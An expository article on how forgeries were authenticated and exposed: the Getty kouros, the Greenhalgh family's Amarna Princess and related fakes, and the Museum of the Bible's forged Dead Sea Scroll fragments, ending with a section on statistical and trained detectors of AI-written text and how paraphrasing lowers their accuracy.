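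Radiocarbon dating gave the crust an age of several thousand years. The team then tested crusts formed by lichens and others made in the laboratory with oxalic acid, and these also gave ages of several thousand years. The scientists did not know where the carbon in a crust came from, so they could not use its radiocarbon age to date the carving.

### The 1992 colloquium

In May 1992 the Getty took the statue to the Museum of Cycladic Art in Athens, where specialists could compare it with excavated kouroi and debate its authenticity.

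Several speakers found it hard to place the statue in any ancient workshop. Sculptors on Thasos worked in an island style, but this figure resembled work from Athens and nearby regions. Angelos Delivorrias said that accepting the statue required assuming, without evidence, that Thasos exported marble in this period and that an unknown artistic center used it. Ismini Trianti argued that someone had combined features of four well-preserved kouroi, taking the shoulders and hands from one, for example, and the feet and base from another. The block was also poor, and its carver had worked around a crack in the forehead. True noted that Archaic sculptors had abandoned other pieces when flaws appeared.

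Brunilde Ridgway replied that excavators had found statues with equally mixed styles. Some details of the Getty kouros had parallels only in obscure pieces, including a poorly illustrated statue on Delos that a forger would have been unlikely to know. Eleanor Guralnick compared its measurements with those of 25 other kouroi and found nothing unusual. The statue's narrow chest and heavy thighs matched the build of an Olympic triple jumper. Ilse Kleemann thought the position of the feet, which turns the figure slightly to its right, followed an Archaic convention too subtle for a forger.

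Two practicing sculptors disagreed about the tool marks. Peter Rockwell saw a consistent technique, with the tool held at a steep angle to the stone. He thought a modern carver could learn it only through "radical retraining". Stelios Triantis objected that no sculptor of kouroi would have hollowed out details with a fine point, as this one had. He also thought the base was designed to stand alone, whereas Archaic sculptors normally fixed a figure into a separate base with lead.

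Ridgway complained that critics counted every detail against the statue. If a detail matched a genuine kouros, they assumed that the forger had copied it, and if it matched nothing, they took it as the forger's mistake. Scholars judge style by comparison with works they already trust, and Helmut Kyrieleis thought the usual criteria stopped working without a secure findspot. The failure of the papers therefore also weakened the stylistic evidence, both for and against authenticity.

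| Check | January 1985 | May 1992 | Strength of the evidence in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Mostly favorable opinions, with some firm doubts | No consensus | Weak to moderate against; genuine kouroi also have odd features |
| Ownership papers | A history back to about 1930, in photocopies | Forged | Conclusive against the history, weak against the statue |
| Type of marble | Dolomite from Thasos | Unchanged | Weak; available to ancient and modern carvers |
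| Tool marks | No known objection | Two sculptors disagreed; no power-tool marks | Moderate in favor |
| Surface | Calcite, supposedly impossible to fake | Calcium oxalate that nobody had fully reproduced | Moderate in favor |

The Art Newspaper reported that none of the Greek scholars present thought the kouros genuine and that most of the others were uneasy. The statue went back on display in California, eventually with a label that dated it to about 530 BC "or modern forgery".

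The Getty removed the kouros when it reinstalled its antiquities galleries in 2018. LACMA on Fire's *Getty Villa 3.0* (2018) reports that Spier, by then the museum's senior curator of antiquities, directed the reinstallation. It also quotes the museum's director, Timothy Potts, as telling The New York Times, "It's fake." Days later the Los Angeles Times published a more cautious account, which Gill quotes in Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018). There, Potts said the museum had not formally classified the statue as a forgery, but that art-historical opinion now leaned against its authenticity.

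### Did first impressions beat science?

The case is often told as one in which experts recognized within seconds a fake that more than a year of laboratory testing missed. Hoving wrote that he knew the statue was a fake "in the blink of an eye", and Malcolm Gladwell retold the moment in his bestseller *Blink* (2005).

Hoving has not been proved right, because nobody has shown that the statue is modern. The laboratory's original argument for authenticity did fail, but other scientific work exposed its errors, and the failure does not show that the statue is fake.

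First impressions also varied. Zeri, one of the firmest doubters, told Hoving that the statue had at first seemed "not so bad" and that his doubts grew as he looked. In April 1992 True, who was trying to prove the statue a fake, had it moved into bright sunlight and found it a "convincing unity". Stories about Hoving's glance leave out the experts whose early impressions were favorable.

These judgments were not independent of the other evidence. By his own account, Hoving told the curators during that first viewing that an acquaintance claimed to have seen a photograph of the statue being made. Harrison had read Margolis's report that the marble was dolomite, so she expected a northern Aegean style and was surprised partly because she did not find it. John Boardman of Oxford had felt uneasy about the statue, but a conservator convinced him that science had shown it to be ancient. He later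 thought he had perhaps been "overpersuaded".

Boardman also tried a rough test of the eye's false-positive rate. He looked through pictures of authentic kouroi, asked himself how he would react if each appeared on the market without documents, and found that he would have doubted several. A museum that required a statue to pass every check, and counted this kind of unease as a failure, would therefore reject some genuine statues. Measuring how reliable quick judgments are would require recording many experts' reactions to many pieces known to be genuine or fake.

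Connoisseurship can still be a useful fast check, partly because it can suggest what to examine next. Spier noticed in a photograph that the torso resembled the kouros, and this led the Getty to repeat its laboratory work and find the mistake about the surface.

### What "cannot be faked" meant

The Getty's original error was to treat a failure to reproduce the surface as proof that it could not be reproduced. This matters when other evidence suggests a forgery. Suppose, for illustration, that the style and papers put the odds at ten to one against a statue being genuine, and that every genuine statue has a certain surface layer. If no forger can make that layer, finding it proves the statue genuine, whatever the other evidence. But if one forgery in ten has it too, finding it only brings the odds to even.

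Baer told the colloquium that a stronger claim would require measurements of how fast such layers grow and proof that people cannot accelerate the process. Without these, the claim that the layer "cannot be faked" meant only that nobody had yet reproduced it.

The same limit applies to the oxalate crust. More than 200 failed attempts to reproduce it are better evidence than one nine-month experiment, but they rule out only the recipes that Podany's team tried. The team dropped formulas that were too exotic, expensive or slow. It reasonably assumed that a forger would want something practical, but one hoping to sell a statue for millions of dollars might have accepted a slower method.

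## The Amarna Princess, where a forged ownership history ended the checking

In September 2003 Bolton Museum, in the north of England, paid £440,000 for an alabaster torso 52 centimeters tall. Experts took it for a daughter of the pharaoh Akhenaten, carved around 1350 BC in the style named after his capital, Amarna. Shaun Greenhalgh, a Bolton man who had left school at 16, had actually made it in his garden shed. Jones (2017) reports in *Scholarly research is flourishing but curators’ ability to judge an object’s quality* that Greenhalgh used basic DIY tools and stained the stone with clay and tea. Unlike the Getty, which had years of laboratory results to argue about, Bolton had only expert opinion and a family story.

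### A statue made to fit a catalogue

Greenhalgh's elderly father, George, posed as the owner. He claimed that his great-grandfather had bought the statue in 1892 at an auction of the contents of Silverton Park, the 4th Earl of Egremont's house in Devon.

The auction really took place, and the Greenhalghs had obtained its catalogue, *Silverton Park: costly, rare and valuable antique furniture*. Few other people could have had one to hand. Looting Matters (2009) found a single copy listed in WorldCat, a shared catalogue of the world's libraries. Bailey (2006), in *How the entire British art world was duped*, identifies three lots that could have included the statue:

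- a draped figure of a female
- five marble statuettes
- eight Egyptian figures

None of these descriptions is detailed enough to identify anything. A page about the statue posted on the Ancient Egypt and Archaeology Web Site in December 2004, when everyone still accepted the statue as genuine, says the catalogue has no recognizable entry for it. The writer suggests that nobody in 1892 would have known what the torso was, and that it might have passed for a classical figure. The 4th Earl was not much of a collector, but earlier earls had been, so the statue could have come from another family house, and before that from Rome. The sale did include two Egyptian mummy cases. Each of these suggestions is reasonable, but together they would explain why almost any statue was missing from the catalogue.

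The catalogue was genuine, so a check for anachronisms, like the one that exposed the kouros's papers, would have found nothing wrong with it. But it showed only that someone had sold Egyptian figures at Silverton Park. The family's word, supported by letters Shaun had forged, was the only link between that sale and this torso. Flynn (2007), in *Faking it*, notes that auction catalogues of the period often had no pictures and little description, which makes it easier to attach a false history to a new object. A forger can also choose the entry first and carve the statue afterward. A match with "eight Egyptian figures" is then at least as likely for a fake as for a genuine piece, so it is not evidence of authenticity.

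### Who approved it, and on what grounds

Bailey's account allows a fairly full list of the institutions that accepted the statue before the purchase:

| Institution | What it did | Basis for its approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bolton Museum | Its Egyptologist, Angela Thomas, studied the torso and compared it with one in the Louvre | Style, quality and the family's history |
| British Museum, spring 2003 | Keeper Vivian Davies and many colleagues examined it informally | Nobody questioned its authenticity |
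| Christie's | Handled the sale and negotiated the price | Presumably its own experts' opinion |
| Inland Revenue | Approved a tax concession for sales to public museums | The statue's supposed "pre-eminent" importance |
| National Heritage Memorial Fund, August 2003 | Asked Jeffrey Spencer, a British Museum curator | Spencer found the style unobjectionable and accepted the ownership history |
| National Art Collections Fund | Consulted the British Museum | The British Museum's expertise |

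The tax concession reduced the cost to Bolton from £500,000 to £440,000. A local trust and the museum's supporters' group also gave small sums.

Six institutions approved the statue, but experts seem to have examined it at only three of them: Bolton, the British Museum and Christie's. The two national funds depended on the British Museum. Looting Matters gives their grants as £360,767 and £75,000, together 99% of the price. If the British Museum was wrong, both funds would be wrong too. Their approvals therefore added no protection, because the probabilities of error can be multiplied together only when the errors are independent. Spencer's opinion was hardly independent either, because his museum had already raised no objection that spring.

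The experts who did look at the statue also knew its story, and Greenhalgh had made the statue to suit that story. Bailey mentions a hole in the bottom, apparently for a 19th-century mount, which seemed to confirm that the torso had been in an old collection. Other details made it look unlike a forger's work. It had no head, although a head would have added greatly to its value, and its edges looked unattractively weathered. An expert who compared the torso with its papers was comparing two things the same family had prepared.

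After the purchase, the statue went straight into an exhibition at London's Hayward Gallery, and the *Burlington Magazine*, a leading art journal, published it among recent acquisitions. These appearances made the statue better known and seemed to endorse it, but they resulted from its earlier acceptance. Gill asked on his blog who at the two funds had double-checked, and listed features that might have prompted more questions: a purchase too good to be true, an anonymous owner, a distinguished pedigree and a well-known auction house.

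Bailey adds that apparently nobody remarked on the coincidence of a statue with a history in Devon turning up at the other end of England in Bolton, whose museum had an exceptional Egyptian collection for its size and was desperate to add to it.

### Why there was no laboratory test

It is hard to tell when a stone was carved, because the rock is millions of years old whether someone carved it in antiquity or last month. Thermoluminescence can't date the carving because sculptors do not fire alabaster, and radiocarbon dating of a surface crust had already failed with the kouros. Flynn goes further and writes that the Amarna Princess could not be scientifically authenticated because stone is "not amenable to testing". Bailey says the same of stone statues in general, unless traces of pigment survive. The Getty's work on the kouros shows that this is an overstatement.

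A laboratory can still study tool marks and surface deposits. Jonathan Tokeley, a restorer of Egyptian antiquities, commented on Looting Matters that it was disingenuous to blame the mistake on a lack of tests for stone. Surface analysis might have found the tea and clay, though Bailey doesn't mention anyone trying it before the purchase. To avoid the mistake, Bolton needed only a test that ruled the statue out. Andrew Burnett, the British Museum's deputy director, told Flynn that scientific tests can sometimes do this, but can very rarely prove an object genuine.

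### How the papers settled a second worry

Museums that buy antiquities also have to check for looting and illegal export. The Silverton Park story removed this worry too, because a statue that had been in Britain since at least 1892 could not have been smuggled out of Egypt recently. Bailey describes "relief" on this point, and thinks people gave the ownership history too much importance without examining it rigorously.

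Concern about looting could thus make a buyer more receptive to a forged history. A museum that worries about illegal export looks for papers showing that an object came from an old collection, and welcomes them when it finds them. It then also treats the papers as evidence that the object is authentic, although nobody has tested them for that purpose.

Gill draws a different lesson in Looting Matters' *The intellectual consequences of forgeries* (2010). He recommends insisting on a collecting history that the buyer can verify, because a rigorous search protects against both fakes and recently looted pieces. This advice is sound if the search checks the link between the object and the record. Confirming that the Silverton Park sale took place would have made the torso look more authentic without providing any evidence about the torso itself.

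### The Assyrian reliefs

The statue stayed on display for more than two years, until the family tried to sell other antiquities. Antiques Trade Gazette's *It was Bonhams and ATG columnist who first raised alarm* gives the best account, based on the prosecution's papers. In November 2005 George Greenhalgh brought the British Museum three carved stone reliefs, supposedly from the palaces of ancient Assyria, in what is now Iraq. The museum wrote the next day that they were genuine. It wanted to buy one that showed a soldier with horses and had a cuneiform inscription. This relief matched a drawing in the museum's collection by Austen Henry Layard, the 19th-century excavator of Nineveh.

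The other two reliefs went to the auction house Bonhams with another vague reference to the Silverton Park sale and the British Museum's endorsement, so a mistaken opinion about authenticity had become part of their paperwork. In early 2006 Bonhams showed one of the reliefs to its consultant Richard Falkiner, who thought it was an obvious fake despite the museum's letter. He said it was too freshly cut and that the stone and style were wrong.

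Falkiner and Chantelle Waddingham, the head of antiquities at Bonhams, took the relief to the British Museum to find out whether it was a 19th-century fake or a modern one. They learned there that it matched Layard's drawing, which a book had reproduced in detail in 1991, and asked whether someone had carved the relief to fit the drawing. According to the prosecution papers, the museum considered this possibility only after they asked. It found a mistake in the cuneiform and a modern design of harness on the horses.

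The NZ Herald likewise reports atypical harnesses and a spelling mistake in the script. Both accounts place the mistake on the relief with the horses, and neither identifies the incorrect sign.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Bailey writes that the suspicions began with John Curtis, the British Museum keeper who examined the reliefs, and Sharp also writes in *The counterfeiters* that Curtis became doubtful and called the police. Antiques Trade Gazette had an interest in crediting the trade, since Falkiner was its columnist, but its version is more detailed and the British Museum gave it no statement in reply. Sharp also reports a different origin for the reliefs, writing that the caller told Curtis his father had bought them at a car-boot sale, an informal market where people sell from their cars. If both reports are right, the family gave the museum and Bonhams different histories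 for the same reliefs.

After the museum doubted the reliefs, they were traced to the same source as the Amarna Princess. In March 2006 police arrested Shaun and George Greenhalgh, seized the statue and found what looked like a sculptor's workshop at a house in Bolton. Bolton Museum then inspected the statue closely and decided that it appeared to be a fake. Shaun pleaded guilty the next year, and the court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. According to *Bolton’s fake Egyptian princess returns to the duped museum* (Bailey, 2011), the grant donors received £304,000 in compensation.

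People later disagreed about whether the statue itself was convincing. Vernon Rapley, who led the police art unit, doubted that any of the family's pieces would deceive people without "the credibility of the provenances". Jones, a former director of the Victoria and Albert Museum, concludes that curators had come to trust documents more than their own eyes. Tokeley claimed that almost everyone in the trade had spotted the statue's mistakes. But Christie's had sold it, and a London dealer in Egyptian antiquities told Flynn that it was "very convincing".

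All these opinions about the statue were given after it was exposed, when its faults were easier to see. Falkiner's view of the relief is better evidence of what a trained eye can do, because he acted on it while the British Museum still believed the relief was genuine. But it doesn't show that he would have rejected the statue, which one dealer considered better than most of the family's work.

### The Risley Park Lanx and the earlier warnings

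The Greenhalghs had used a published record in the same way more than ten years earlier. In 1729 a plowman at Risley Park in Derbyshire found a large Roman silver dish, or lanx. The finders broke it up and the pieces later disappeared, but the antiquarian William Stukeley published an illustrated account in 1736. In 1991 George Greenhalgh offered what seemed to be the same dish for sale in London, with a supposed will that left it to his family. Ancliff's *The Risley Park Lanx* describes it as 26 pieces soldered together. It sold for about £100,000 and went to the British Museum.

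The museum's analysis found that the silver was Roman but the dish was not. Looting Matters (2008) quotes *The Times*'s 1992 explanation that someone had probably assembled the original fragments soon after their discovery, made a mold from them, and melted them down to cast a replica. A scholarly notice in 1994 also described the dish as a casting, apparently made from the original metal. The composition of the silver and the family's story suggested this innocent explanation. But testing the metal cannot show when the dish was cast, so old silver in a new dish can mislead a laboratory, just as old clay in a new pot can.

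The source of the silver is still uncertain. A newspaper reported in 2007 that Shaun had melted Roman coins in a small furnace on top of his fridge. Melted coins would explain the test result even if the lanx contains no metal from the lost dish, but the silver could also have come from other old objects. Burnett told Flynn that the museum was looking at the lanx again and had not formed a final view. The police have since exhibited the lanx among Greenhalgh's fakes.

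The lanx had also given the authorities a chance to stop the family. Dick Ellis, a former head of Scotland Yard's art unit, told Flynn that paintings supposedly by the Scottish artist S. J. Peploe circulated from the early 1990s until the paint fell off and the trail led to a family in Bolton. Sharp reports Ellis's complaint that managers vetoed an investigation into a suspect artwork from the Greenhalghs because it was not a high enough priority. When the lanx, a silver plate, raised new doubts about the family, another police team twice started work on the case and twice dropped it for something else. Flynn adds that Robert Anderson, the British Museum's director until 2002, had discussed his own doubts about the lanx with Ellis. Some people at the museum therefore suspected one heirloom before their colleagues approved another from the same family. Nobody connected the two, possibly because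 the statue's owner had asked for anonymity.

Checking a seller's other goods can succeed where checking one object fails, because a clear mistake in any piece can expose the forger. If experts have a 5% chance of recognizing each fake, independent of the others, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one in 20. This helps only if somebody records who sold what and re-examines the earlier sales. Each piece from a suspect seller still needs its own examination, since a forger may also own genuine antiques. If someone sells only once, there are no other goods to check.

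## The Museum of the Bible's Dead Sea Scroll fragments, forged on ancient leather

The Museum of the Bible in Washington, D.C., has 16 small fragments that it once believed came from the Dead Sea Scrolls. All are modern forgeries, written on leather that is probably ancient. Scholars had published 13 of them as genuine after studying the text and handwriting. Much of the evidence against them came from comparing fragments from different sellers.

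The real scrolls are Jewish manuscripts about 2,000 years old and include the oldest known copies of the Hebrew Bible. Bedouin herders found the first ones in 1947 in caves at Qumran, near the Dead Sea. A Bethlehem dealer known as Kando bought many pieces from the Bedouin and resold them. By 1993 the supply seemed to have run out. *Nine Dubious “Dead Sea Scrolls” Fragments from the Twenty-First Century* (Davis, Rabin and colleagues, 2017) reports that Kando answered "Those days are gone!" when the Norwegian collector Martin Schøyen asked him for more that year.

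But new fragments began to appear in 2002, many of them through Kando's son William. The Lying Pen of Scribes' *A Database of Post-2002 Dead Sea Scrolls-like Fragments* now counts over 100. Steve Green, the museum's founder and the president of the craft-store chain Hobby Lobby, bought his 16 fragments from four sellers between 2009 and 2014, including seven directly from William Kando.

### Why the age of the leather doesn't help

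Radiocarbon dating of a scroll shows roughly when the animal that supplied the skin died. The result is the same whether someone wrote on the skin soon afterward or 2,000 years later. A forger who writes on a blank piece of ancient skin can therefore pass the test, just as forgers of ceramics did with old clay.

Davis and colleagues still think radiocarbon dating is worthwhile for most manuscripts, because blank parchment or papyrus of the right age is hard to find. They warn that the Dead Sea Scrolls may be an exception, since many small blank pieces of skin could survive. According to National Geographic (2017), archaeologists had recently found blank parchment in one of the caves, and at least one post-2002 fragment had reportedly been carbon dated.

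The scrolls scholar James Charlesworth has seen blank ancient leather in circulation. In National Geographic's *'Dead Sea Scrolls' at the Museum of the Bible are all forgeries*, he says he used to tell Bedouin sellers that a piece was worthless without writing, and so "inadvertently suggested how to make it valuable". In the 1950s Roland de Vaux, who led the early excavations, had already described a forgery with a few lines of clumsy, meaningless Hebrew in modern ink on a blank piece of old skin.

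Dating the ink is difficult. One research group had reported that the age of soot-based ink affects how it scatters laser light, but Davis and colleagues could not confirm this in their own experiments. Investigators instead tried to work out whether the ink or the damage came first. If a scroll decayed in a cave, its ink should have cracked and flaked along with the skin. Ink that runs into a crack or lies on top of old dirt must have been added later.

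### From suspicious handwriting to the laboratory

The museum's 13 fragments appeared in *Dead sea scrolls fragments in the Museum collection* (Davis, Duke and Tov, 2016). The book relied on scholarly analysis without scientific testing, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In the summer of 2016, another team published Schøyen's collection but left out nine fragments it had come to suspect. Michael Langlois, a specialist in ancient handwriting, had noticed in 2014 that the ink on one of them was unusually shiny and visible even where the surface of the skin was missing.

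Kipp Davis, an editor of both books, then compared more than 30 fragments from the two collections for *Caves of Dispute* (Davis, 2017). He kept finding the same problems, including clumsy writing, crooked lines and letters that shrank or bent to fit a damaged edge. Some of the text was also suspiciously close to modern printed editions. A museum fragment from the Book of Nehemiah seemed to include a Greek alpha where a 1937 edition of the Hebrew Bible uses one to mark a footnote. Anyone with the right reference book could check this, as with the postal code on the Getty's letters.

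One of Schøyen's fragments, from the Book of Enoch, contained wording that a modern scholar had tentatively suggested for a damaged line in a genuine scroll. An earlier editor had put that line together from two scraps, and Langlois had since argued that they did not belong together, which cast doubt on what might have looked like confirmation of the scholar's guess.

In April 2017 the museum asked BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research, to test five of its fragments. The museum opened that November with five fragments on display and labels warning that nobody had verified them. In October 2018 BAM reported that all five it had tested had features inconsistent with an ancient origin, and the museum took them off display.

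Museum of the Bible's *A Journey for the Truth* lists the six fragments that Davis had singled out as especially suspicious. Only three of them were among the five that BAM tested. The other two fragments it tested came from different sellers and also failed, so forgery was not confined to the fragments that had attracted the most suspicion.

Scholars did not yet agree on how many were fake. Before BAM had reported, Langlois wrote in *Neuf fragments de manuscrits de la mer Morte douteux* that he believed all 13 published fragments were forgeries. Davis was confident that at least seven were, according to The Algemeiner's *US Bible Museum Says Five Dead Sea Scrolls Fragments Fake*.

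In February 2019 the museum hired the art fraud investigator Colette Loll to examine all 16 fragments. She insisted that the museum have no say in the findings and that her report be made public. Her team of five conservators and scientists finished in November and concluded unanimously that every fragment was a forgery.

### What the instruments showed

The strongest evidence came from examining the fragments under microscopes. On many fragments, ink had pooled in cracks or run over torn edges, and on others it lay on top of a mineral crust. Abigail Quandt, a conservator on the team, told National Geographic that the leather was so brittle that the forgers had struggled to control their pens. Scholars had attributed the resulting awkward letters to untrained scribes.

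BAM's scientists had found the same thing on Schøyen's fragments. On one from the Book of Samuel, an electron microscope that also identifies chemical elements detected a faint trace of sediment through the ink. It matched the sediment in nearby cracks, so the ink was applied over the dirt. A papyrus fragment had evenly sized grains of salt, like table salt, scattered over it, and some had ink on them.

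Magnification also helped to identify the material. Nearly all the genuine scrolls are on parchment, but at least 15 of the museum's fragments are on leather, which is thicker, bumpier and more fibrous. The two materials look very similar to the naked eye but obviously different under a microscope, according to Christianity Today's *Fake Dead Sea Scrolls Displayed at Museum of the Bible* (2020). One fragment has a row of holes like those in Roman shoes, so the forger may have cut up old footwear.

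Infrared spectroscopy, which can also detect glue in fake ceramics, showed that a shiny amber coating on the fragments was protein, most likely animal-skin glue. The glue would have strengthened the leather for writing, and it imitated the gummy look of genuine scrolls, where collagen in the skin has broken down into gelatin. Because animal glue is also made from collagen, the coating's chemistry is weaker evidence of forgery than the fact that every fragment is heavily coated.

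Researchers mapped the elements in the leather with X-ray fluorescence, which detects the X-rays that each element gives off when hit by other X-rays. They found that calcium had soaked deep into the leather, probably because someone had used lime to remove the animal's hair. Scholars had long thought that this method came into use after the scrolls were written, although recent evidence suggests that a few genuine ones may have been prepared with lime. If the older view is right, the leather could be ancient and still be too young for a Dead Sea Scroll.

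The forger also seems to have dusted the fragments with clay minerals like those found at Qumran. Yirka (2020), in *Dead Sea Scroll fragments in The Museum of the Bible*, reports that this happened after the writing. Dirt on top of the ink is therefore poor evidence of age, because a forger can easily add it, though getting fresh ink under an existing crust is much harder.

| Evidence | Needed to see it | Possible innocent explanation |
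|---|---|---|
| Footnote mark from a printed Bible | A reference book | A stray stroke that looks like an alpha |
| Letters that fit a damaged edge | A good photograph | An unskilled scribe or a rough surface |
| Ink in cracks, over torn edges and on top of crust | A microscope | None that is convincing |
| Leather instead of parchment | A microscope | An unusual but genuine scroll |
| Coating of animal glue | Infrared spectroscopy | Natural decay or an old repair |
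| Signs of lime | X-ray fluorescence | Some genuine scrolls may also have been limed |

### Why nobody had looked earlier

Cost is a poor explanation for the delay, because the most expensive tests were not the decisive ones. In June 2015, researchers spent two days examining several of Schøyen's fragments on site with a digital microscope.

Buyers probably accepted the fragments because they seemed to come from a trustworthy source. The dealer Kando had handled many of the genuine scrolls, and buyers had heard rumors that his family kept more in a Swiss vault. The lack of an excavation record also seemed normal, because many genuine pieces had passed from the Bedouin to dealers.

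The people who studied the fragments were mostly experts in texts and handwriting, and they found explanations for the oddities they saw. *The Case for Retraction of Academic Authentications of Forged Fragments* (Klawans, 2025) gives several examples. The handwriting specialist Ada Yardeni repeatedly suggested that a scribe had used a worn-out pen. Charlesworth, puzzled by the mixture of letter styles on a fragment owned by a university in California, proposed an elderly scribe who still used forms he had learned in his youth. Charlesworth also wrote that he had tried and failed to prove this fragment a fake, but Klawans now counts it among the likely forgeries.

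### What the fragments revealed as a group

A worn-out pen could plausibly explain one badly written fragment, but not dozens. Papyrus is made of two layers of fibers that cross at right angles, and scribes at Qumran usually wrote along the fibers. Davis and colleagues found four post-2002 papyri, supposedly from four different scrolls, with writing that runs across the fibers. If one genuine papyrus in ten had this feature (an invented figure), all four would have it by chance only once in 10,000 times.

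That calculation assumes that the four papyri are unrelated. A shared oddity can show a common source without showing that the source is a forger. Langlois at first suggested that some of Schøyen's strange fragments, if authentic, might come from an unknown site. The ink on top of old damage counts against that explanation.

The choice of texts was suspicious too. Klawans says about one in five fragments in a random group from Qumran should be biblical, yet 12 of the 13 in the museum's book were. But collectors don't buy at random, and a Bible museum naturally prefers biblical texts. Schøyen's experience is more troubling. In early 2009 he asked William Kando for fragments of particular books, including Nehemiah, Samuel and Enoch, and by the end of the year he had fragments of all three.

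Loll's team found that the museum's 16 fragments had been forged in the same way, although they came from four sellers, which suggests a common source. Other evidence also links the sales. The Genesis fragment that Green bought from the book collector Michael Sharpe had come from William Kando, and an old photograph shows that two scraps from the last purchase, in 2014, were once a single piece.

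None of this identifies the forger. Kando has denied selling any inauthentic fragments, Sharpe said he had no idea his was fake, and the sellers may have been deceived themselves.

Between 1999 and 2003, the Kando family also sold Schøyen several fragments that Davis and colleagues consider probably authentic. Two editors of the book on his collection later concluded that at least ten of its 26 manuscripts were forgeries, so up to 16 may be real.

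### Publishing the results

The museum did not release BAM's full report in 2018, because forgers could have used it to make better fakes, according to Associates for Biblical Research's *Tests Show Some Dead Sea Scroll Fragments are Forgeries*. In March 2020, however, it presented Loll's findings at a symposium and put the report of more than 200 pages online. Davis and colleagues had faced the same dilemma with Schøyen's fragments and also decided to publish.

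Because the investigation was open, other scholars could criticize it. Emanuel Tov, the lead editor of the 2016 book, told National Geographic that the report had not proved beyond doubt that all the fragments were forged, because nobody had done similar tests on undisputed scrolls to show what was normal.

Nongbri (2020), in *Forgeries, Inks, and Writing Surfaces*, thinks Tov has a point about the chemistry. There are perhaps 900 different scrolls, but several of the studies the report used for comparison had between one and 11 samples. BAM had more material for comparison. According to *The contribution of material analysis to the identification of forged writing materials*, BAM's method relies on comparison with genuine scroll fragments studied over ten years.

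Nongbri is nevertheless convinced that the fragments are fake because they have no documented history, their script is irregular and their ink sits on top of damage. He objects to news stories that credited high-tech science alone. The ink evidence depends much less on knowing what a normal scroll contains. An ancient scribe might have written on a flawed skin, but these fragments are supposed to be scraps of longer texts, so ink should not run over an edge that formed when the scroll fell apart.

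Brill, which published the 2016 book, retracted it in August 2020 and noted that its editors still disagreed about the proof. *Retraction* (Tov, 2026) records that Brill has since retracted Tov's 2014 article about three other fragments, from the Book of Amos, after they were confirmed to be modern forgeries.

The roughly 100,000 genuine fragments have a separate history going back to the discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, so these findings don't cast doubt on them. But the findings affect research that mixed genuine fragments with the post-2002 ones. The Lying Pen of Scribes warns that the post-2002 fragments still influence scholarship and two leading Bible study programs, Accordance and Logos.

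## Statistical detectors of AI-written text and the rewriting that defeats them

Unless the generator added a watermark, a detector of AI-written text can examine only the words, which anyone can change. It has no physical material to test, such as leather or ink. Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human-written. Published results on rewritten text range from near-perfect detection to almost none, depending on the detector and the rewriter.

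### Surprise scores and trained classifiers

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then choosing one of the more likely tokens. Some detectors run a text through a language model to measure how probable each token was. A token with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 6 bits for 1/64.

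Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the words of one four-word phrase, and 1/2, 1/64, 1/4 and 1/32 to the words of another. The first phrase has a total surprise of 6 bits, or 1.5 per word, and the second has 14 bits, or 3.5 per word, so the first looks more like machine output. But text on some subjects is more predictable no matter who writes it, so the better detectors compare the surprise with a baseline.

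Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's surprise with the surprise expected if the model had chosen each word itself. Suppose the expected surprise for both phrases had a mean of 8 bits and a standard deviation of 3. The first phrase, at 6 bits, would score (8 − 6)/3 = 0.67, and the second, at 14 bits, would score (8 − 14)/3 = −2. Higher scores point to AI. Binoculars divides the text's average surprise per word by a measure of the surprise that one of its two language models assigns to the other's predictions. If that measure were 2 bits per word, the phrases, which average 1.5 and 3.5 bits per word, would score 0.75 and 1.75. For Binoculars, lower scores point to AI. Real detectors calculate these scores over hundreds of tokens.

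The other family of detectors, trained classifiers such as Pangram, consists of neural networks that learn from labeled examples of human and AI text. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Pangram's developers rely on "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and train it further on such cases. Epoch AI describes Pangram's competitor GPTZero as measuring surprise and how much it varies through a text, whereas *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTZero as a trained neural classifier.

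Classifiers do best on the kind of text they were trained on. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) trained five classifiers on standard collections. All five had AUROCs of at least 0.994 on similar texts but did worse on texts of a different kind.

### A mathematical limit, and how more text raises it

In 2023 Krishna and colleagues released DIPPER, a language model that rewords a passage while keeping its meaning. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, they reported that rewording with DIPPER cut the true-positive rate of DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. As a defense, they proposed that AI companies store everything their models write and search it for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked, which works only if the companies cooperate.

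The same year, Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the weakness was fundamental. They proved a limit on every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a human's does. It is 0 if humans and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

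The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible true-positive rate, capped at 100%, against the false-positive rate and taking the area under the line gives the formula. If TV is 0.1, the AUROC can't exceed 0.595, and a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts. If TV is 0.9, the AUROC limit is 0.995, which barely restricts detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models got better at imitating people.

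Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is 0.1 for a single sentence and about 0.68 for 100 independent sentences, which raises the limit on AUROC to about 0.95. For 400 independent sentences, the limit is 0.999.

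Both arguments are mathematically sound, but neither establishes how large the total variation distance is for a real model. The reply is more useful to a platform that can pool hundreds of posts from one account than to a teacher with a single essay. It also depends on some difference remaining between human and machine sentences. If a rewriter removed every difference, collecting more sentences wouldn't help.

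Text length matters for some detectors and not others. Shill and Nandi found that cutting texts to 50 words reduced Fast-DetectGPT's true-positive rate from 72% to 32% but barely affected Binoculars. RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser, seemed to improve on short texts, from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human-written ones.

### Altering the human texts too

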